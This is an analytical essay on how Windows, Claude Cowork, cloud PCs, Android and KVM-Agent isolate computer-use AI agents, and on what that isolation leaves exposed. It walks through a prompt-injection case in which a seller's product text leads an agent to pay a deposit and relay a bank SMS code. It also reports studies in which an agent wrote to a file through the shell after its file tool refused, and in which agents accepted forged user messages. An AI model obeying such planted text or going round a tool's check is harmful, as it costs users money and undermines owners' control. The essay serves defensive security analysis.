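Microsoft introduced agent accounts with Copilot Actions, an experimental agent that clicks and types in Windows apps. The agent and the apps it starts run under a standard account without administrator rights, according to Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025). The agent works in an "agent workspace", a separate Windows session with its own desktop. The user can keep working on the normal desktop, watch the agent and take over.

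The workspace separates the agent from the user's programs more firmly than Windows separates those programs from each other. Microsoft also promises to defend the workspace as a security boundary, which it never did for User Account Control. Because Windows treats the agent as another user, some early testers saw the warning "Someone else is still using this PC" when they tried to shut down.

The agent's access to files is broader. According to Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025), an agent can get read and write access to the user's Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos folders. Since a December 2025 test version, the user can choose for each agent whether to always allow this, be asked each time or never allow it. The agent can also open any folder that every account on the PC can open, and use any app installed for all users.

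Those six folders contain much of what people would want to protect, and a hijacked agent with permanent access could read or delete all of it. Browser logins are probably safer because browsers normally store them elsewhere in the user's profile, so the agent's browser should start logged out. Microsoft's page doesn't cover logins or the clipboard.

Microsoft has since built a more general system, Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC). Developers list the files and network destinations an agent may use, and Windows enforces the list. Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) describes two main forms of isolation. Process isolation confines a program inside the user's own session. Session isolation gives the agent a different account and separates its desktop, clipboard and input devices from the user's, partly to stop the agent from sending input to the user's windows.

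The June preview supported only sessions without an interactive desktop. The project warned in its notes against treating any of its profiles as a security boundary, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft recasts Windows as a platform* (2026). Exame's *Microsoft traz novas ferramentas de IA para o Windows* (2026) reported that Microsoft made MXC generally available on 7 October. According to Clubic's *Microsoft veut empêcher les agents IA de faire n'importe quoi*, session containers in that release have their own desktop and clipboard, so agents can operate apps there.

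Windows attributes everything a session container does to that container's own identity, and Microsoft lets companies' administrators track agent accounts in the usual event logs. Other parts of the record are less complete. Microsoft says Windows should have a tamper-evident log, in which any later change would be detectable. Detailed reports of refused access exist only for process containers, according to Clubic. In October, Microsoft said that Entra, its identity service for organisations, would "soon" help to distinguish agents' activity from users'. Even a complete log would show only that the agent opened a file, not which email or web page led it to open the file.

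Microsoft also relies on approval. In October, it demonstrated a new version of Copilot that collected tax documents from several folders, put them in an archive and drafted an email to an accountant. According to Infobae's *Microsoft habilitó que Copilot busque, ordene y envíe archivos propios* (2026), Copilot then waited for the user's approval before sending the email. Users will have separate switches for letting Copilot read files and letting it act in Windows.

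### Claude Cowork's two halves

Claude Cowork, the part of Anthropic's desktop app that carries out longer tasks, runs code in a virtual machine but operates apps on the user's real desktop. In March 2026, the security firm Pluto Security examined the Mac version's logs, program code and virtual machine disk image.

The virtual machine runs Linux, and the user has to approve each folder before the agent can use it there. Each session gets its own account and a freshly formatted disk. The main service inside the virtual machine runs with full rights and most of its optional protections switched off, so isolation depends mostly on the boundary around the virtual machine. Network access is much more restricted. Programs in the virtual machine cannot connect to the network directly, and their traffic goes through a relay on the Mac that allows only listed sites. When Pluto's researchers had the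 agent fetch a page from an unlisted site, the relay blocked the request.

None of this applies when Claude browses the web through Chrome or uses the Mac's apps. An optional browser extension lets Claude control the user's Chrome, with the user's cookies and logins. The extension puts Claude's tabs in a separate group, but the grouping is only visual because those tabs share a browser profile with the user's.

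The two halves also weaken each other, because the same agent uses both. Suppose a hostile web page gets Claude to read a contract in an approved folder. The relay would stop a program in the virtual machine from sending the contract to an unlisted site, but Claude could type the text into a form in Chrome, which the relay does not cover. Claude might refuse, but the virtual machine would not prevent the transfer.

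Cowork's logs contain every tool call with its inputs, its results and the model's reasoning. That is a fuller record than a Windows event log gives, but Pluto found three problems with it:

- Any program on the Mac could read the files.
- Some transcripts remained on the disk after the user had deleted the session.
- When a user sends Claude a task from a phone, the logs do not show whether it came from the phone or the desktop.

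The first problem weakens the isolation between apps in a new way. If the hostile notes app from the parcel errand ran unsandboxed on a Mac, it might not need to steer the agent, since it could look for the friend's messages in the agent's transcript.

### Cloud computers and virtual displays

Microsoft's Windows 365 for Agents puts the agent on a separate, company-managed Windows PC in the cloud. This protects the files on the user's own computer if the agent is hijacked. Microsoft says that a hijacking would affect only a disposable cloud machine, but it could also affect any online account that the agent has logged in to from that machine, because an order or a payment takes effect at the shop or the bank. *TClone* notes the practical drawback that users have to move their data and work to a machine that the provider controls.

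Google's Computer Control gives an assistant up to six apps on a virtual display, which stops the agent from seeing or tapping whatever else is open on the phone. But those apps are presumably the user's own copies, with their stored data and logins.

### What KVM-Agent gives up

*KVM-Agent* is a free tool that sets up virtual machines for coding agents, each with a graphical Ubuntu Linux desktop. In *Coding Agents in KVM*, Nagashima (2026) explains why he chose virtual machines over the alternatives. A separate physical computer leaves no route from the agent's system into the user's, but requires a second machine. A separate Linux account is the easiest to set up, but it shares the kernel with the user's programs, and the agent cannot install system software without administrator rights that would defeat the separation. Containers, which isolate groups of programs on a shared kernel, have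 similar weaknesses. A virtual machine has its own kernel, so the agent can have full control inside it while the user keeps control of the real computer.

Nagashima assumes that an attacker may take over everything inside the machine, so his precautions concern what the user puts there and what can get out.

- Account passwords, passkeys and recovery codes stay outside. The agent gets access tokens, which an attacker inside the machine can steal and use. Deleting the machine does not cancel them.
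- The machine has internet access by default, so an attacker can send data out. A firewall inside it blocks the user's local network, but an agent with full rights can switch that firewall off.
- The clipboard is shared. Users need it to copy login links from the virtual machine to their trusted browser, and Nagashima judges this worth the risk that the agent will see what they copy elsewhere.
- The agent can alter any log inside the machine, so those logs are no reliable evidence after an attack.

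Sharing the clipboard for convenience reopens the boundary. When a user copies a password on the real computer, the agent may be able to read it.

| Design | Files the agent can reach | Logins | Windows | Clipboard | What the logs attribute to the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows agent workspace (2025 preview) | Six user folders if allowed, and shared folders | Probably none until someone signs in there | Its own desktop | Not documented | Actions under its account |
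| Windows session container (MXC) | Those listed in the policy | Probably none until someone signs in there | Its own desktop | Separate | Actions under its own identity |
| Cloud PC | Those on the cloud PC | Those used on the cloud PC | The cloud PC's | Unclear | Activity visible to the company's administrators |
| Android Computer Control | Whatever the chosen apps can open | Presumably the apps' existing ones | Up to six apps | Unclear | Unclear |
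| Cowork, code | Approved folders | None from the user's browser | None on the Mac | Unclear | Every tool call |
| Cowork, computer use and Chrome | Whatever the apps can open | The user's own | The real desktop | Probably the user's own | Every tool call |
| KVM-Agent | Those in the virtual machine | Tokens the user supplies | The virtual machine's | Shared | Whatever the agent leaves in the log |

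These logs are for the computer's owner. In all of these designs, a shop or messaging service normally receives the request from the user's account, so its own records would still name the user.

### The parcel errand with one login

Suppose the user gives the agent a virtual machine with a browser that is logged in only to the shopping site. The agent opens the order, reads the delivery time and reports it. The user then texts the friend.

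The hostile notes app is on the user's phone, so its notifications never appear in the agent's machine. The agent can't access the login codes or the bank either. But it can still read the seller's product description, which a hostile seller could use to make it order something with a saved card, change the delivery address, send the order history to another site or report a false delivery time. The agent may still have all three properties in Meta's Rule of Two, but with much less at stake.

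The boundary works well here because nothing inside it belongs to any other part of the user's life. But the agent has done only half of the task, and the user has moved the result across the boundary manually.

### The parcel errand with three logins

Now suppose the user is tired of doing the other half and logs the machine in to the text-message service as well. Later the user adds the bank, so that the agent can pay redelivery fees. A hostile seller writes in the product description that the customer must confirm the delivery by paying a deposit to a certain account. If the agent obeys, the theft could go like this:

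1. The agent reads the seller's text on the order page.
2. It opens the bank's site, where the user is logged in, and enters a transfer to the seller's account.
3. The bank sends a confirmation code by text message.
4. The agent reads the code in the text-message window and types it into the bank's page.
5. The bank transfers the money.

The virtual machine has worked correctly: the photos, email and work files on the user's real computer are untouched, and the user can delete the machine. But the transfer has already gone through, and the bank's records show a customer who entered the right code. The code was meant to add a second check, which it can't do if the agent can read the messages.

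A bank that requires a fingerprint on the user's phone would stop the theft at step 3, if the user checks the amount and the payee.

Counting the one-way pairs of apps inside the machine, as on the 40-app phone, shows what the wall achieves and what it leaves.

| Logged in inside the machine | Routes between apps | Can the agent finish the errand? | What a hostile seller could reach |
|---|---|---|---|
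| Shopping | 0 | No, the user sends the text | The shopping account |
| Shopping and messages | 2 | Yes | Also every conversation and login code |
| Shopping, messages and bank | 6 | Yes, and it can pay a fee | Also the user's money |

The six routes are less than 0.4% of the phone's 1,560, but they include the ones between the bank and the messages, which an attacker would want most. The guest operating system keeps the three apps' files and memory apart, as the phone did, and the agent gets around that separation in the same way.

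The errand needs the setup in the second row. The attacker has no open bank session to use, but the login codes are still exposed. An attacker who already knew the user's bank password could trigger a code and have the agent forward it.

### The missing walls inside

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-0 by Default*, make the same point about agents in general. A processor runs the kernel at its most privileged level, ring 0, and ordinary programs at a less privileged one. They argue that an agent has no such lower level. The user's request, a web page and a downloaded add-on all reach the same model, and any action the model chooses runs with the user's full authority.

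One study tested the comparison between agents and operating systems by looking in current agents for counterparts to 116 protective and functional mechanisms from operating-system textbooks, such as memory management and audit logs. It found a full match for 11. Another 65, or 56%, were missing, and most of those were protections. The remaining 40 were weaker versions that depend on the model's good behaviour, altered versions, or mechanisms new to agents. Sandboxing the whole agent did not change any of the verdicts on protection inside it.

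Li and colleagues also ran 13 experiments on Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, three coding agents, to test 25 mechanisms whose enforcement was unclear from the documentation. The results matched the analysis for 16 mechanisms, made the description of seven more precise and changed two verdicts from "missing" to "degraded". In one experiment, an agent's file tool refused to write to a file, but the agent could still write to it through the command line because the check covered only the tool, not the whole process. When resuming a saved conversation, all three agents accepted a forged entry in it as a message from the user.

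The study excludes browser and computer-use agents, so 65 is not a count of the protections that a cross-app agent lacks. It also gives every mechanism equal weight, although a missing audit log and a missing scheduling feature differ in importance. The underlying problem also applies to cross-app agents, because they too put everything they read into one model. A separate session or virtual machine cannot distinguish a tap the user asked for from one the seller asked for.

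Niu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens*, tested OpenClaw and two related products. OpenClaw is an agent that runs continuously with access to its owner's files and accounts. The researchers ran each of 406 attack tasks in a container and planted marked credentials there. They then checked automatically for the marks in places the credentials should not reach, such as outgoing messages and the agent's memory files. Depending on the product and the model, between 20% and 70% of the attacks succeeded.

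The tests show that credentials can leak from an agent inside a container without anyone breaking out of it. Niu and colleagues trace some of these leaks to the agent using a single set of credentials for every outgoing request, whatever prompted the request. The tests used containers for safety and repeatability, so the results do not measure how much harm a container prevents.

Changes inside the agent helped with some models. SeClaw, a version of OpenClaw with added defences, reduced the attack success rate against GPT-5.4 from 70% to 22%, partly by removing features that attackers could use. Against Claude Opus 4.6, the rate was about 22% on all three products, so the added defences made almost no difference.

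### One machine for each task

People who favour separate machines or accounts can reply that isolation inside one matters only if its contents need protecting from each other. If everything in a machine belongs to one task, an attacker who takes it over gains only what belongs to that task. For this reason, Nagashima recommends at least one virtual machine for each project. He accepts that an attacker could take a project's code and credentials, and says the approach suits research where keeping the code secret is not the main concern. *From Computer-Use Agents to Agent-Use Computers* similarly recommends that the owner grant further access only when a specific task requires it.

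*TClone* reports that desktop tasks used about a quarter of the available system calls and a tiny share of the files, which supports narrow limits. The calls and files used differed by application, so a limit set for one task could be much tighter than one that has to suit them all. But the number of files is a poor guide to how sensitive they are. A browser keeps the logins for dozens of sites in a handful of files, so an agent that needs one login may get them all.

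The parcel errand could use two machines, one logged in to the shop and one to the text-message service. An ordinary program could pass the result between them and accept only a date and two times. The seller's text could still make the agent on the first machine report the wrong time, but its instructions would not reach the agent that can send messages. This works because a delivery window has a fixed form. If the user wanted to tell the friend the seller's explanation for a delay, the program would have to let free text through, and that text could contain hostile instructions.

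Separate machines also take time and effort to create. In *TClone*'s tests, copying the workspace with standard tools took so long that the model's thinking accounted for less than half of the total time. *TClone* copies a running desktop faster by having the copy share memory with the original until either one changes it. Whole tasks ran 1.9 times as fast as with ordinary virtual machines and 1.5 times as fast as with a standard tool for copying containers. The agent can try something in a copy, and the user can then keep or discard the result.

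A copied desktop includes the user's open windows, browser sessions and logins, which makes it convenient but also means it gives little protection against theft. If the original is logged in to the bank, the copy is too. Discarding the copy restores a deleted file but does not bring back money or a text message that the agent has sent. *TClone* therefore adds separate controls that can restrict outside actions or ask for approval before the system keeps a sensitive change.

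A new, empty machine avoids the copied logins, but the user has to sign in again for every task. Many people will probably sign in once and keep the machine, and after a few months it will contain most of their accounts. KVM-Agent relies on the user to follow the rule of one machine per project. Windows stores folder permissions per agent, not per task, so a user who chooses "Allow always" for a tax return also gives the agent access to the same folders during the parcel errand.

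Even when a machine serves a single task, its login can give it too much access. Nagashima can limit a GitHub token to one project's code and give it an expiry date, but shopping sites and messaging services usually offer only a login to the whole account. A machine set up to send one text to a friend would still contain all the user's conversations, including codes from the bank.
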